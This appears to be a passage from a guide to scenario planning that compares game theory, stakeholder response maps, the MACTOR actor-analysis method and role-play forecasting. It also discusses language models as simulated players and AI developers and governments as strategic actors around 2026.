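The prediction from even a small game depends on what the team believes about the players. Reversing the order of GreenWorld's two least preferred outcomes changed the prediction from dirty disposal to green disposal. The players' beliefs about each other also matter. If GlobeTrade wrongly thinks that GreenWorld cannot afford a campaign, it will keep its ships and be surprised by the campaign. An analyst can be skilled at solving games without knowing what a real campaign group wants or what a real company thinks the group wants.

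### When more than one outcome can last

Some games have several equilibria. Suppose GlobeTrade has one large rival with the same preferences, and that if both go green, freight rates rise enough for each to score 8.2, as GlobeTrade does in Global Cooperation. This assumption, too, is only for illustration. The table gives GlobeTrade's score:

| | Rival goes green | Rival stays dirty |
|---|---|---|
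| **GlobeTrade goes green** | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| **GlobeTrade stays dirty** | at most 6.0 | 6.0 |

The limit of 6.0 in the lower left follows from the weights, since a dirty company that earns the highest returns on the scale still scores 0 on its other objective. Each company's best response is to do what the other does, so both going green and both staying dirty are equilibria. Both companies prefer the green outcome, but neither wants to be the only one to change.

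The team can write these as two branches of one storyline. Both branches start with the same companies, aims and costs, and diverge because the companies form different expectations. GlobeTrade goes green if it thinks the probability *p* that its rival will do so is above about 48%, the point at which 8.2*p* + 4.0(1 − *p*) exceeds 6.0. In one branch, a large charterer announces that from 2029 it will hire only from companies with clean disposal contracts, and each shipowner concludes that the others will comply. In the other, the charterer makes the same announcement but grants an exemption within a month, and nobody changes.

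A treaty that binds its members only after enough states have joined can help with this kind of problem. The Hong Kong Convention had such a threshold, so a state could join early without being the only one bound by its rules.

The result depends on the rival's aims. If a rival gives avoiding dirty breaking a weight of *w*, green disposal alongside a green competitor scores 7(1 − *w*) + 10*w*, while staying dirty could score up to 10(1 − *w*). Staying dirty can be better if *w* is below 3/13, or about 0.23. On GlobeTrade's scales, this means valuing clean disposal at less than $39 a ton, compared with GlobeTrade's $87. Such a rival may stay dirty whatever GlobeTrade does, and the only equilibrium is then for both companies to stay dirty. An announcement would achieve little in that case, so the green branch would need inspections, fines or a port that turns dirty companies' ships away, and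 the storyline would have to explain who pays for them.

The team can use this to check its end states. If a scenario for 2035 has one green company scoring 4.0 against dirty competitors, that company has a reason to change back. The team should explain what prevents this, or treat the situation as a stage toward another outcome. A state can also last without being good for anyone, as when both companies stay dirty although both would prefer to be green.

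Separate branches are worth writing only when they would lead the focal organisation to plan differently. A port authority deciding whether to build a clean dismantling dock needs both branches, because the dock would have customers in one and stand empty in the other. A coastguard that tracks ships at sea might not need either branch.

### Tracing a chain of responses

In *Modelling Stakeholder Dynamics for Supporting Group Decision and Negotiation*, Eden and Ackermann (2021) consider game theory useful but often slow and hard for managers to follow. Their alternative uses goals and arrows instead of scores. It builds on their earlier *Strategic Management of Stakeholders* (Ackermann and Eden, 2011), which offered top management teams three techniques drawn from stakeholder research.

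One of their tools is the stakeholder influence network, which Cairns and colleagues describe as a diagram of the formal and informal relationships between stakeholders. A team uses it to judge who will be watching the organisation's next move and whose goals that move might endanger. For an AI safety institute, the ministry's control of its budget would be a formal link. An informal link might run from a developer's head of policy to the minister she once worked for. If the institute published a damaging test result, the developer could complain to the minister, and the institute might hear about the complaint from its own ministry.

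The 2021 method also considers how stakeholders respond to one another's responses. The team places the stakeholders on a power–interest grid, chooses the 10 to 12 with the most power and interest, and lists four or five core goals for each. About a third of the suggested goals are usually means to something else, and the team keeps these as possible strategies. It then draws an arrow from one goal to another wherever achieving the first would help or hinder the second.

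The team uses this map to ask how each affected stakeholder would respond to a proposed strategy, and who would respond to those responses. It then changes the strategy to avoid the worst of them and repeats the process. Eden and Ackermann call this a thought experiment and advise managers to take each stakeholder's point of view. They also warn that people often react on impulse, which a team can represent more easily on the map than in a game where players calculate their best responses.

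Their example comes from an organisation responsible for airport security. Sixteen senior managers had half a day of a two-day workshop for the exercise. They were worried about a terrorist attack at the airport and started from a vague proposal for better communication between security and the rest of the aviation system. After checking it against the map, they proposed technology to connect gate staff, senior security officers and the police. They wanted the connection to be visible so that it would also discourage people who hoped to deceive the screeners.

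The managers then traced two chains of responses. In one, security staff feel better about their jobs and help develop the system. The system reduces disruption and makes aircraft safer, and staff morale rises further. In the other, passengers see more people being stopped, and newspapers report that the stops look racist, then run a story about incompetent staff. Politicians begin to worry about re-election. Better morale contributes to both chains, because staff who use the system more may also stop more people.

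The map's arrows have no strengths or dates, so the managers had to judge for themselves which chain would prevail. They also worked with a short list of stakeholders. The facilitators pressed them to add more, but the managers were short of time and sure they had the important ones. Eden and Ackermann describe what the managers expected but do not compare it with what staff, newspapers and politicians later did. They acknowledge that a team may forget that the goals on its map are informed guesses.

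When stakeholders' responses are particularly important, Eden and Ackermann suggest turning the map into a system dynamics model, a computer simulation of quantities that build up and feed back on one another. In *Integrating modes of policy analysis and strategic management practice*, Eden, Ackermann and colleagues (2008) use stakeholder analysis before the simulation to decide who should take part. They use it again after the simulation has identified the most promising policies, to test how people inside and outside the organisation would react.

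Eden and Ackermann's managers were improving their own organisation's strategy, but a scenario team leaves the focal organisation out of its scenarios, so it has to start from a different point. The team can start with another actor's decision, such as a ban on beach breaking by the Bangladeshi government, and follow the responses without trying to soften them. It may need a chain of responses that would be a defect in a manager's plan.

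### Influence, alliances and conflicts in MACTOR

The French futurist Michel Godet and his colleagues developed MACTOR, the "matrix of alliances and conflicts", as part of La Prospective. In *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, Arcade, Godet and colleagues explain that they wanted a simple tool for making better use of what teams already knew about actors. They analyse the actors before building the scenarios, which departs from the usual order in intuitive logics. They then build the scenarios from unanswered questions about how the balance of power will change.

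The team begins with a table that lists every actor in both the rows and the columns. It writes each actor's aims in the diagonal cells and the means that one actor could use against another in the other cells. Actors seldom reveal their own strategies, so Arcade and colleagues recommend asking each actor about the others and piecing together the partly true answers. The team then uses the table to identify the issues on which the actors will confront one another and the objectives at stake in each.

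It then rates how strongly each actor can influence each other actor, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). An actor may also have influence through a third party. MACTOR adds this indirect influence with the formula

*T*ᵢⱼ = *I*ᵢⱼ + Σₖ min(*I*ᵢₖ, *I*ₖⱼ)

Here *I*ᵢⱼ is the direct influence of actor *i* on actor *j*, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the total. For each possible intermediary *k*, the formula adds the weaker of the two links, *i* to *k* and *k* to *j*.

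In the ship-breaking case, a team might study the Bangladeshi government, GlobeTrade and the yard workers. Suppose that the government has a direct influence of 3 on GlobeTrade and 4 on the workers. GlobeTrade has 1 on the government and 2 on the workers. The workers have 3 on the government, through votes and protests, but 0 on GlobeTrade. These ratings are invented. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the direct influence and the second is the indirect influence:

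| Influence of | on the government | on GlobeTrade | on the workers | Total exerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government** | – | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 9 |
| **GlobeTrade** | 1 + 2 = 3 | – | 2 + 1 = 3 | 6 |
| **Workers** | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | – | 6 |
| **Total received** | 6 | 6 | 9 | |

The workers cannot put pressure on GlobeTrade themselves, but they can press the government, which can press GlobeTrade, a route the scoring method missed. Both links have a strength of 3, so the workers' indirect influence is 3. If GlobeTrade could easily send its ships to India instead, the government's influence on it might be only 1, and the workers' indirect influence would also fall to 1.

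MACTOR also calculates a power coefficient for each actor. It subtracts the influence that comes back to the actor through others, *F*, from the total influence the actor exerts, *M*. It then multiplies the result by *M* / (*M* + *D*), where *D* is the total influence the actor receives, and rescales the coefficients so that their average is 1. In the example, *F* is 4 for the government, 1 for GlobeTrade and 3 for the workers. The products are 5 × 9/15 = 3.0 for the government, 5 × 6/12 = 2.5 for GlobeTrade and 3 × 6/15 = 1.2 for the workers. Dividing by their average gives power coefficients of 1.34, 1.12 and 0.54. The workers exert as much influence as GlobeTrade but have about half its power, because they depend more on the others.

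The team next records how strongly each actor supports or opposes each objective, from +4 to −4:

| Objective | Government | GlobeTrade | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep breaking ships on the beaches | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Build green yards in Bangladesh | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Make shipowners pay for clean disposal | +3 | −4 | 0 |

For each pair, MACTOR averages the strength of the two positions on each objective, ignoring the signs. It adds up the averages where the actors agree, and separately those where they disagree. The government and GlobeTrade, for example, agree only about green yards, so their agreement is (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5. Multiplying every position by its actor's power coefficient before averaging gives the weighted values:

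| Pair | Agreement | Agreement weighted by power | Disagreement | Disagreement weighted by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and GlobeTrade | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Government and workers | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| GlobeTrade and workers | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

On these ratings, the shipping company and the labourers are natural allies, although one wants cheap disposal and the other wants jobs. A team that classed them as winner and loser would probably miss this. The government might be able to separate them by guaranteeing displaced workers jobs in the green yards. The workers might then stop defending the beaches, leaving GlobeTrade to oppose the shipowners' charge alone. The scenarios can follow what happens with and without the guarantee.

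Weighting can hide how strongly an actor feels. The workers' strong support for beach breaking falls from +4 to 2.1, while GlobeTrade's mild support rises from +2 to 2.2. The weighted scores are almost the same, but the workers would probably protest in the streets over the issue and GlobeTrade would not. A team should keep the unweighted table beside the weighted one to distinguish how much an actor cares from how much it can do.

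Arcade and colleagues illustrate MACTOR with air transport around Paris, as analysts saw it in 1978 looking ahead to 1990. Residents near the airports cared about only one of the five objectives, stricter noise standards, but they ranked second among the six actors when indirect influence was counted, because they could put pressure on the state. The charter airlines were the weakest. Arcade and colleagues conclude that the Paris Airport Authority had practically no interest in allying itself too openly with them, and quote a magazine that described Europe's charter companies in late 1989 as "on their last legs".

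This example is not evidence of successful prediction. The research dates mostly from the 1970s, but Godet and his colleagues developed MACTOR in the 1980s. They redrew the table of actors from memory, when they already knew what had become of the charter airlines. They also report that adding priorities and power did not greatly change their initial analysis, so a simple count of agreements and disagreements produced most of the findings. They say that later MACTOR studies were almost always confidential.

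In *Actor Strategy and Prospective Approaches*, Assontia Djoudji has since applied the method to eleven groups involved in aid projects in Cameroon. In *Analyser les stratégies d'acteurs*, Fetoui, Frija and colleagues (2019) taught it with a case about managing rangelands in southern Tunisia and noted that the software is free to download.

MACTOR identifies likely allies and opponents but does not predict what they will do. Its matrices do not record how much GlobeTrade would gain from each course of action if the government moved first, so a team cannot use them to find a best response or a Nash equilibrium. Arcade and colleagues suggest that some patterns of influence might point to a Nash equilibrium, but they offer this as an idea for future work.

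They also advise against fighting an actor on one issue while counting on its support on another. This may be prudent for an airport authority, but it is a poor assumption about how other actors behave. Governments often quarrel over trade while cooperating on fisheries.

### What a workshop can manage

Eden and colleagues want methods for public problems to be inclusive, analytic and quick. They find it fairly easy to combine any two of these qualities but extremely hard to combine all three. The airport managers' map was quick, and all sixteen managers could contribute, but they had to judge the balance between the two chains by eye. A small game allows close analysis of one confrontation, but participants need help to set it up and may not accept a result they cannot follow.

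MACTOR can include many actors but takes far longer. For the Paris airports, analysts considered 12 actors and more than 30 objectives. Rating every pair of actors takes 132 judgements, and recording every position takes at least 360 more. Arcade and colleagues also expect analysts to study past trends thoroughly and interview the actors before filling in a matrix. They recommend including 10 to 20 actors and, in the most complex cases, studying each issue separately. The software speeds up the calculations but not the discussions that produce the ratings.

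A team with one day can start with a map of responses and look for the point where the story could go either way. If two or three actors decide what happens there, the team can use a small game to find which choices could last and whether there is more than one such outcome. If the result depends on who joins whom, the team can use MACTOR's matrices for only the actors involved in that issue. The AI safety institute's storyline about talks on inspecting data centres might need both methods. Once two governments have joined the talks, a game can help the team work out whether either would leave. Whether a government joins may depend on an alliance at home between its army, its AI developers and the voters who fear an accident.

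## Imagining other people's decisions compared with acting them out

Games, response maps and MACTOR's matrices all depend on a guess about what an absent party wants and how it would react. Most organisations leave that guess to experts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) cites a 1987 survey of 59 forecasting practitioners, 85% of whom worked for organisations that used expert opinion to forecast competitors' actions. Only 8% worked for ones that used formal game theory, and 7% for ones that used role-play, in which people take the parties' roles and interact until a decision emerges.

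Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity generator, was one of the few companies to try role-play. In 1999 the government split its remaining generating business into three companies, and Contact wanted to know how everyone would behave in the new wholesale market. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. Their decisions in these roles conflicted so sharply with their own beliefs about the market that they ignored the results. They then turned to game theory, which did not help. A Contact manager later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future", and the company suffered for ignoring it.

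### Six real conflicts

One manager's recollection is weak evidence, so Green compared the methods on six conflicts whose outcomes he knew:

- Artists' Protest: artists demanded financial support from a government, which gave in.
- Distribution Channel: the manufacturer Philco proposed a scheme for commercial cooperation, and the decision was a long-term commitment.
- 55% Pay Plan: American football players and team owners fought over shares of revenue, and the players went on a long strike.
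- Zenith Investment: senior managers of a steel company with conflicting interests had to decide on new plants, and bought two.
- Panalba Drug Policy: the board of a pharmaceutical company made a decision that set its interests against those of the people taking one of its drugs.
- Nurses Dispute: nurses went on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors.

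All participants worked from the same descriptions and chose from the same lists of possible decisions. For unaided judgement, 290 people read a description and picked the decision they thought most likely. For game theory, Green e-mailed 558 specialists, and 21 of them supplied forecasts. For role-play, 933 people, most of them university students, acted out the conflicts in groups.

Each role-player read about one role before reading about the conflict. In the sessions Green ran himself, players wore name badges, introduced themselves in character and could arrange formal meetings or talk privately. They could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts in the description. Most groups had between half an hour and an hour. Each group then matched its decision to one on the list, or recorded what it would probably have decided with more time.

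The table shows the share of each method's forecasts that were correct, starting with the conflict that role-players forecast best. "Chance" is the probability of picking the right decision from the list at random.

| Conflict | Role-play | Game theorists | Unaided judgement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses Dispute | 82% of 22 | 50% of 14 | 68% of 22 | 33% |
| Panalba Drug Policy | 76% of 83 | 84% of 19 | 34% of 68 | 20% |
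| Distribution Channel | 75% of 12 | 31% of 13 | 5% of 42 | 33% |
| 55% Pay Plan | 60% of 10 | 29% of 17 | 27% of 15 | 25% |
| Zenith Investment | 59% of 17 | 22% of 18 | 29% of 21 | 33% |
| Artists' Protest | 29% of 14 | 6% of 18 | 5% of 39 | 17% |
| **Average of the six percentages** | **64%** | **37%** | **28%** | **27%** |

People using unaided judgement did no better on average than guessing. The game theorists did somewhat better, but only because of Panalba, where the board decided alone and the consumers had no chance to respond. Green suggests, following the economist Herbert Gintis, that people behave like the self-interested actors of economic theory in impersonal markets, but quite differently when they deal with one another face to face. In *Assessing Game Theory*, a commentary on Green's article, Armstrong (2002) compares the methods on the other five conflicts. The game theorists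 got 28% right, no better than chance, and the role-players got 61%.

Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, added three conflicts to those five. By then he called the method "simulated interaction", because people also use role-play for purposes other than forecasting. Game theorists got 31% of 102 forecasts right, so they no longer did better than students using unaided judgement, who got 32% of 357 right. Simulated interaction got 62% of 105 right.

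Green's significance tests treat each forecast as separate evidence. But 22 groups acting out the same nurses' strike mainly provide evidence about that strike, so counting conflicts is safer. In the 2002 results, role-play beat the game theorists in five of six conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, role-play would win at least five about 11% of the time. Role-play also beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts, which would happen less than 2% of the time if those methods were equally good. The evidence that role-play beats unaided judgement is therefore fairly strong, but its advantage over game theory is less certain than the averages suggest.

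### Thinking harder about the other side

Members of a scenario team may deliberately take another party's point of view rather than just guess what it will do, as negotiators and managers often learn to do. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this advice on nine conflicts. They use the term "role-thinking" for imagining alone what another party would decide.

The participants were 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. According to a 2014 blog post about the paper, participants read descriptions of the situation and of every role. They then predicted which decision each party would prefer, from a list of three to six options, and judged how likely that decision was to happen.

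| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Role-thinking, naval postgraduates | 101 | 31% |
| Role-thinking, second-year students | 107 | 33% |
| Simulated interaction, novices | from earlier experiments | 60% |

Simulated interaction was more accurate than role-thinking in all nine conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 500 tries.

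Greater expertise does not seem to make people much better at predicting others' decisions by imagining them. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and more experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones. Innovations Report's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* adds that the experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they felt most sure of and 41% of the 35 they felt less sure of. With so few forecasts, that gap could easily be due to chance, but it gives a team no reason to trust its most confident member.

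The psychologist Nicholas Epley reached a similar conclusion about much simpler tasks. He and his colleagues ran 25 experiments with more than 2,800 people, according to ACCA's *A matter of perspective*. In Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise*, Epley describes some of the tests, such as judging a person's feelings from a photograph of their face. He warns that imagining oneself in another person's place does not improve accuracy and may reduce it. He suggests asking the person instead, which a scenario team can do with a nurse or a ship-breaker but seldom with a foreign general.

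### Why acting might help

Green's explanation is that role-play lets complexity and emotion into the forecast, whereas analysts have to simplify a conflict before they can reason about it. An experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, which Green cites, suggests a more specific mechanism. They told half the participants that they would represent the complainant in a legal dispute and the other half that they would represent the defendant, then gave everyone the same material about the case. The two groups interpreted the material in self-serving ways and gave different estimates of a fair judgement. This bias makes people poor judges of their own disputes, but it is useful in a role-play because the real parties have it too.

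Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım (2011), in *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy*, likewise found that assigning people different organisational roles changed how they adjusted forecasts. Their groups also strongly favoured optimistic forecasts. So a role can shift a group's judgement in a particular direction, and whether this improves the forecast depends on whether the real decision-makers are influenced in the same way.

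The experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from taking a role and how much from confronting an opponent, because role-thinkers did neither. In the Panalba conflict, the role-players all sat on the same board and had nobody to bargain with, yet they were right 76% of the time, against 34% for unaided judges. This suggests that taking a role and arguing with colleagues was enough to improve accuracy, at least in that conflict.

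### How far the experiments can be trusted

In his commentary, Armstrong accepts that Green's design was biased but says that the biases favoured game theory. He concludes that role-play's real advantage is probably larger than the 44% reduction in errors that Green reported, and that game theory's advantage over unaided judgement may not be real. Armstrong was hardly neutral, because most of the unaided and role-play forecasts for four of the six conflicts came from experiments he and his colleagues had run.

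Studies comparing role-play with unaided opinion share data, which makes the literature look larger than it is. Armstrong and Hutcherson, in *Predicting The Outcome of Marketing Negotiations*, first published in 1989, reported that role-play was right 53% of the time in two marketing studies and unaided opinion only 7%. Armstrong's 2001 handbook chapter on role-playing reported that across five actual situations, 56% of 143 role-play predictions were correct, compared with 16% of 172 predictions from unaided experts. Green took much of his data from the same experiments. His 2004 paper added about 30 new role-plays, and the 2011 paper used earlier role-play results for its comparison. A convincing replication would need other researchers and conflicts that neither Green nor Armstrong chose.

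The choice of conflicts also matters because some ended surprisingly. In Distribution Channel, only 5% of unaided judges chose the right decision, far fewer than the 33% expected from guessing, so most people found a wrong answer more plausible. The outcome of the Nurses Dispute was easier to foresee, and role-play's lead over unaided judgement was only 14 points, compared with 70 in Distribution Channel. Armstrong took several conflicts from newspapers, magazines and a book of case histories, whose writers may prefer surprising outcomes. If so, unaided judgement will do better in ordinary disputes than these averages suggest.

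The comparison is even weaker as a test of game theory. Fewer than 4% of the specialists whom Green approached made forecasts. Those who did spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, and neither more time nor more experience made them more accurate. Green had five economics students read the specialists' accounts of how they had reached their answers and rate how far they had applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Green replies that he was testing what game theorists do when someone gives them a practical forecasting problem. His study is a fair test of hiring a game theorist for an hour, but it provides little evidence about a team that spends a day working out what GlobeTrade would gain from each course of action and how a campaign would change that.

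In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replies that his commentators' concerns do not threaten his conclusion that forecasters should prefer role-play. He is probably right on the evidence from these conflicts, but the concern that the conflicts are few and unusual remains.

### The consequence for scenario methods

Wright and Goodwin, who propose building storylines from stakeholders' motives, each published a commentary on Green's 2002 article. They cite his role-play results as evidence for letting workshop participants speak for absent stakeholders. But Green's successful forecasters acted the roles. The people in his experiments who considered the parties from outside did about as well as chance, and the result was almost the same in the 2011 study for people who tried to see the conflict through the parties' eyes.

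Wright and Goodwin, citing Wright's 2002 commentary, also argue by analogy that if the same basic motives and values decide most conflicts, people's own experience of past conflicts should be a strong guide to new ones. This is a plausible explanation of why students could imitate nurses and football players, but it does not explain why other students with much the same life experience could not predict the same disputes by thinking about them. Experience may help people choose what to do in a quarrel without helping them foresee what others will do.

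The scoring method is even closer to what Green and Armstrong tested. Their role-thinkers judged which decision each party would prefer and how likely that decision was, which is a rougher form of scoring a party's strategies and rating its power to carry them out. The role-thinkers were right about a third of the time.

The scoring method might still do better than role-thinking. It breaks the judgement into smaller parts, its users can research a company for days, and workshop teams discuss their estimates, whereas role-thinkers worked alone. Green and Armstrong assume that groups of role-thinkers would have done no better than individuals, and the 2014 blog post suggests testing this. Advocates of scoring could run a similar test by giving the nine conflict descriptions to several teams, having them score the parties' objectives and power, and comparing the accuracy of their predictions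 with the 60% for simulated interaction. Until someone does this, a team has more reason to trust the scoring method to explain why an actor might choose something than to predict what the actor will choose.

### Bringing role-play into a workshop

A full storyline contains too many decisions to act out, so a team should save role-play for the few events that the rest of the storyline depends on. According to Armstrong's handbook chapter, role-play predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to large changes. The institute's storyline has such an event in 2029, when two governments decide whether to continue their talks on inspecting data centres.

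The team would first write the roles and a short description of the situation in 2029. Each delegation might include a diplomat who wants an agreement, a general who wants to keep a military lead, and an executive from an AI developer who does not want inspectors to see the company's training methods. None of the six players should have helped write the storyline, since its writers already know how they want the talks to end. Players read their own roles first, then the shared description, and do not see one another's private aims. The delegations meet separately before they negotiate, and an observer notes what each was willing to give up and what made it change its mind.

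The role-play should come before the team settles on strong or weak coordination as an end state. Otherwise, the facilitator will be tempted to treat any session that ends differently as a failure.

Green found that most role-play groups chose the actual decision in five of his six conflicts, but a single group could easily have chosen differently. If each group has a 75% chance of being right, as in Distribution Channel, a majority of five independent groups will be right about 90% of the time. When the set-up misleads people, running more groups makes the majority less likely to be right. If each group has only a 29% chance, as in Artists' Protest, a majority of five will be right about 15% of the time.

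Minority results are also useful to a scenario team. If four groups agree on limited inspections and the fifth walks out, the team has the outline of a main storyline and a branch, with a recorded reason for the difference. It should not report the odds as 80 to 20, because five sessions are too few and all used the same description.

Running several groups takes fewer resources than one might expect if students or junior staff can play. Green estimates that ten role-plays of one conflict, with six players each, would take the equivalent of 50 hours of expert time, including 40 hours to write the description. His more experienced players showed no clear advantage. Two groups that included professional negotiators and mediators played the Nurses Dispute for an hour and a half without reaching agreement, although both then correctly said how it would have ended.

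Some exercises have other purposes. Forum for the Future's *playing the future* describes Changing Currents, a game in which thirty people from civil society, business and the public sector negotiated in London as events unfolded. They formed coalitions, lobbied finance ministers and union leaders, and responded to sudden shocks. Forum for the Future values the game for building empathy and strategy. Participants may well gain both, but this is not evidence that the real parties would act as the players did. Wright and Goodwin mention a hostile variant in which a "red team" tries to do an organisation as much damage as possible. They expect it to produce only malicious acts such as sabotage, so it can supply shocks for a storyline but not a balanced account of the other parties.

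The published accuracy figures do not carry over to a scenario for 2035. Green's players chose from a short list that included the right answer, but nobody can list every outcome of talks that have not begun. A team can let players invent their own decisions, which may turn up options it had missed, but then it cannot compare the result with what random guessing would produce. The real conflicts were also under way when the decisions were made, so the descriptions could state who the parties were and what they had demanded. A description of 2029 is a guess, so a team can learn from the role-play only what these parties might do if the world by then resembles the description.

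Players' backgrounds may matter more as well. A New Zealand student knows a good deal about how nurses and managers in New Zealand talk to each other, but would have to draw on newspapers and films to play a member of China's Politburo. Recruiting people who have worked with such officials would help in that case, even though experts did not outperform novices when they forecast decisions without acting out the roles.

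### Language models as players

Recruiting people is the main obstacle to repeating a role-play, and language models remove it. A team can run the 2029 talks hundreds of times overnight, but the setup determines which forecasting method the runs resemble. Asking one model what a foreign government will do is equivalent to unaided judgement, and asking it to take that government's point of view first is role-thinking. To get closer to simulated interaction, the team needs separate copies of the model, each with one role and no access to the others' instructions, that exchange messages until they reach a decision. Green's results give a reason to try this arrangement, but his participants were people, and the methods may rank differently for models.

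In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Humans and models broadly agreed on how to respond but differed significantly in particular actions. The simulated players' discussions were also implausibly harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in that experiment, so these results can't be used to predict what current models do. But they suggest quickly checking, before trusting a set of runs, whether the simulated players ever quarrel and whether changing a general's temperament changes the decision.

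Even close agreement with human experts would not show that a model can predict real decisions. A fictional crisis has no actual outcome, and the experts playing it are themselves standing in for the real decision-makers. In Green's experiments, more than a third of the human role-players' forecasts were wrong, and a model that imitated the role-players perfectly would make the same mistakes.

Testing models against real outcomes is harder than testing people, because a model's training data may describe how the conflict ended. Green excluded a game theorist's forecast for Artists' Protest because the game theorist recognised the case. A model could have learned all six cases from Green, who put the descriptions online and discussed the decisions in his article. Changing the names would not reliably prevent recognition. A sound test would use unresolved disputes. Researchers would record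 the decisions of models and human role-players, wait for the parties to settle, and compare both sets of decisions with what happened.

Running a simulation many times can also create false confidence. If 900 of 1,000 simulated talks end in a treaty, that shows how often the model produces a treaty from that description, not how likely real governments are to sign one. All the runs share the model's tendencies, and when one model plays both sides, the two delegations may understand each other better than rival governments would. Using a different model for each side reduces this problem only if their tendencies differ.

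The team can rerun a scenario with models many times with little effort, which is most useful for testing the effect of changing one fact at a time. Suppose the talks usually succeed when both governments believe they are equally advanced in AI, and usually fail when one privately believes it is a year ahead. The team has then found a condition worth investigating and can ask people who know the governments whether those governments would react the same way. Model runs can also expose gaps in the briefing before 24 people spend an afternoon playing it, and may produce moves that the storyline's writers overlooked. The team should check that the actor has a motive for each such move and the means to carry it out, as it would for a move suggested by a human participant.

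## AI developers and governments as actors

Anyone who plays a party in the 2029 talks, whether a student or a language model, needs a briefing on what that party wants and can do. For AI developers and governments, a team can take much of it from the public record, because in 2026 both announced in unusual detail what they would do about the pace of AI development. They also hoped the announcements would influence rivals, voters and investors, so the team has to check the announcements against their conduct.

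### What developers want and what limits them

A team that scores a developer as Cairns and colleagues scored GlobeTrade might start with four objectives: revenue, a lead over rivals, safety and reputation. However, developers often want the lead as a means to something else. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company at the front has more influence to pull others towards better practices, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A team that scores the lead as well as the research, revenue and influence it brings would count it twice. It should score the lead separately only if it has evidence that a developer wants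 to win for its own sake.

A developer can also use its reputation to influence other developers. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this, and he calls the effect a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise the practice to show that they fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance. Since Amodei heads Anthropic and his claim reflects well on it, a scenario team could give developers a small gain from visible caution and check whether the storyline still works without it.

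A developer's main options are to release a model, delay it, pause a whole class of work, or coordinate with rivals:

| Option | Main gain | Main cost | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Revenue and new customers | Harm from an unsafe model | Too few chips to serve customers, or a regulator that can block the release |
| Delay one model | Time to make it safer | Weeks or months of lost sales | Investors, or staff who would leave for a faster rival |
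| Pause a class of work | Time to find out what is going wrong | Rivals catch up while expensive chips stand idle | The same people, with stronger reasons |
| Coordinate | Time without losing ground | Trade secrets at risk from inspectors | Competition law, or one firm that refuses |

The team needs to specify an option's length and scope before rating a developer's power to carry it out. For example, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later it announced that it would postpone pre-training its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks. Its new shareholders evidently did not prevent a short delay, but the team can infer little from this about whether they would accept a year without a new model. For illustration,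 the team might rate a developer's power to delay one model by six weeks at 9 and its power to stop all training for a year at 2.

The scope of a pause matters because a developer can use the idle chips and staff for something else. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News. It also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. If a storyline includes only "the company pauses", readers can't tell whether the company stopped learning how to build stronger models or just stopped building the largest one.

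### What governments want and can do

Governments want security, economic growth and public safety, and these aims conflict. The US government titled its 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*, as archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on safeguards with six technology companies. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he said at the same event, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and predicted that there would probably be no second place. A team that considered only the accord or only the speech would misjudge how much weight the government gives each aim.

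Four of a government's options bear most directly on developers and rival states:

| Option | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Inspectors find out how a developer tests and guards its models. | Inspectors need expertise and access to trade secrets. |
| Export controls | A rival state gets fewer advanced chips. | Other countries have to cooperate, and the rival may learn to make its own. |
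| Treaties | Rivals accept the same limits. | Each side has to check that the other is complying, and legislatures may refuse to ratify. |
| Procurement | Firms have to supply test results to win government contracts. | It has no hold over firms that do not want the contracts. |

These options interact. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on AI safety. In his second essay, he describes this step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Officials in Beijing could see the two parts as a single policy, under which China agrees to go slowly while the United States denies it chips. A team modeling the Chinese government's response should therefore score the whole package, not just the treaty.

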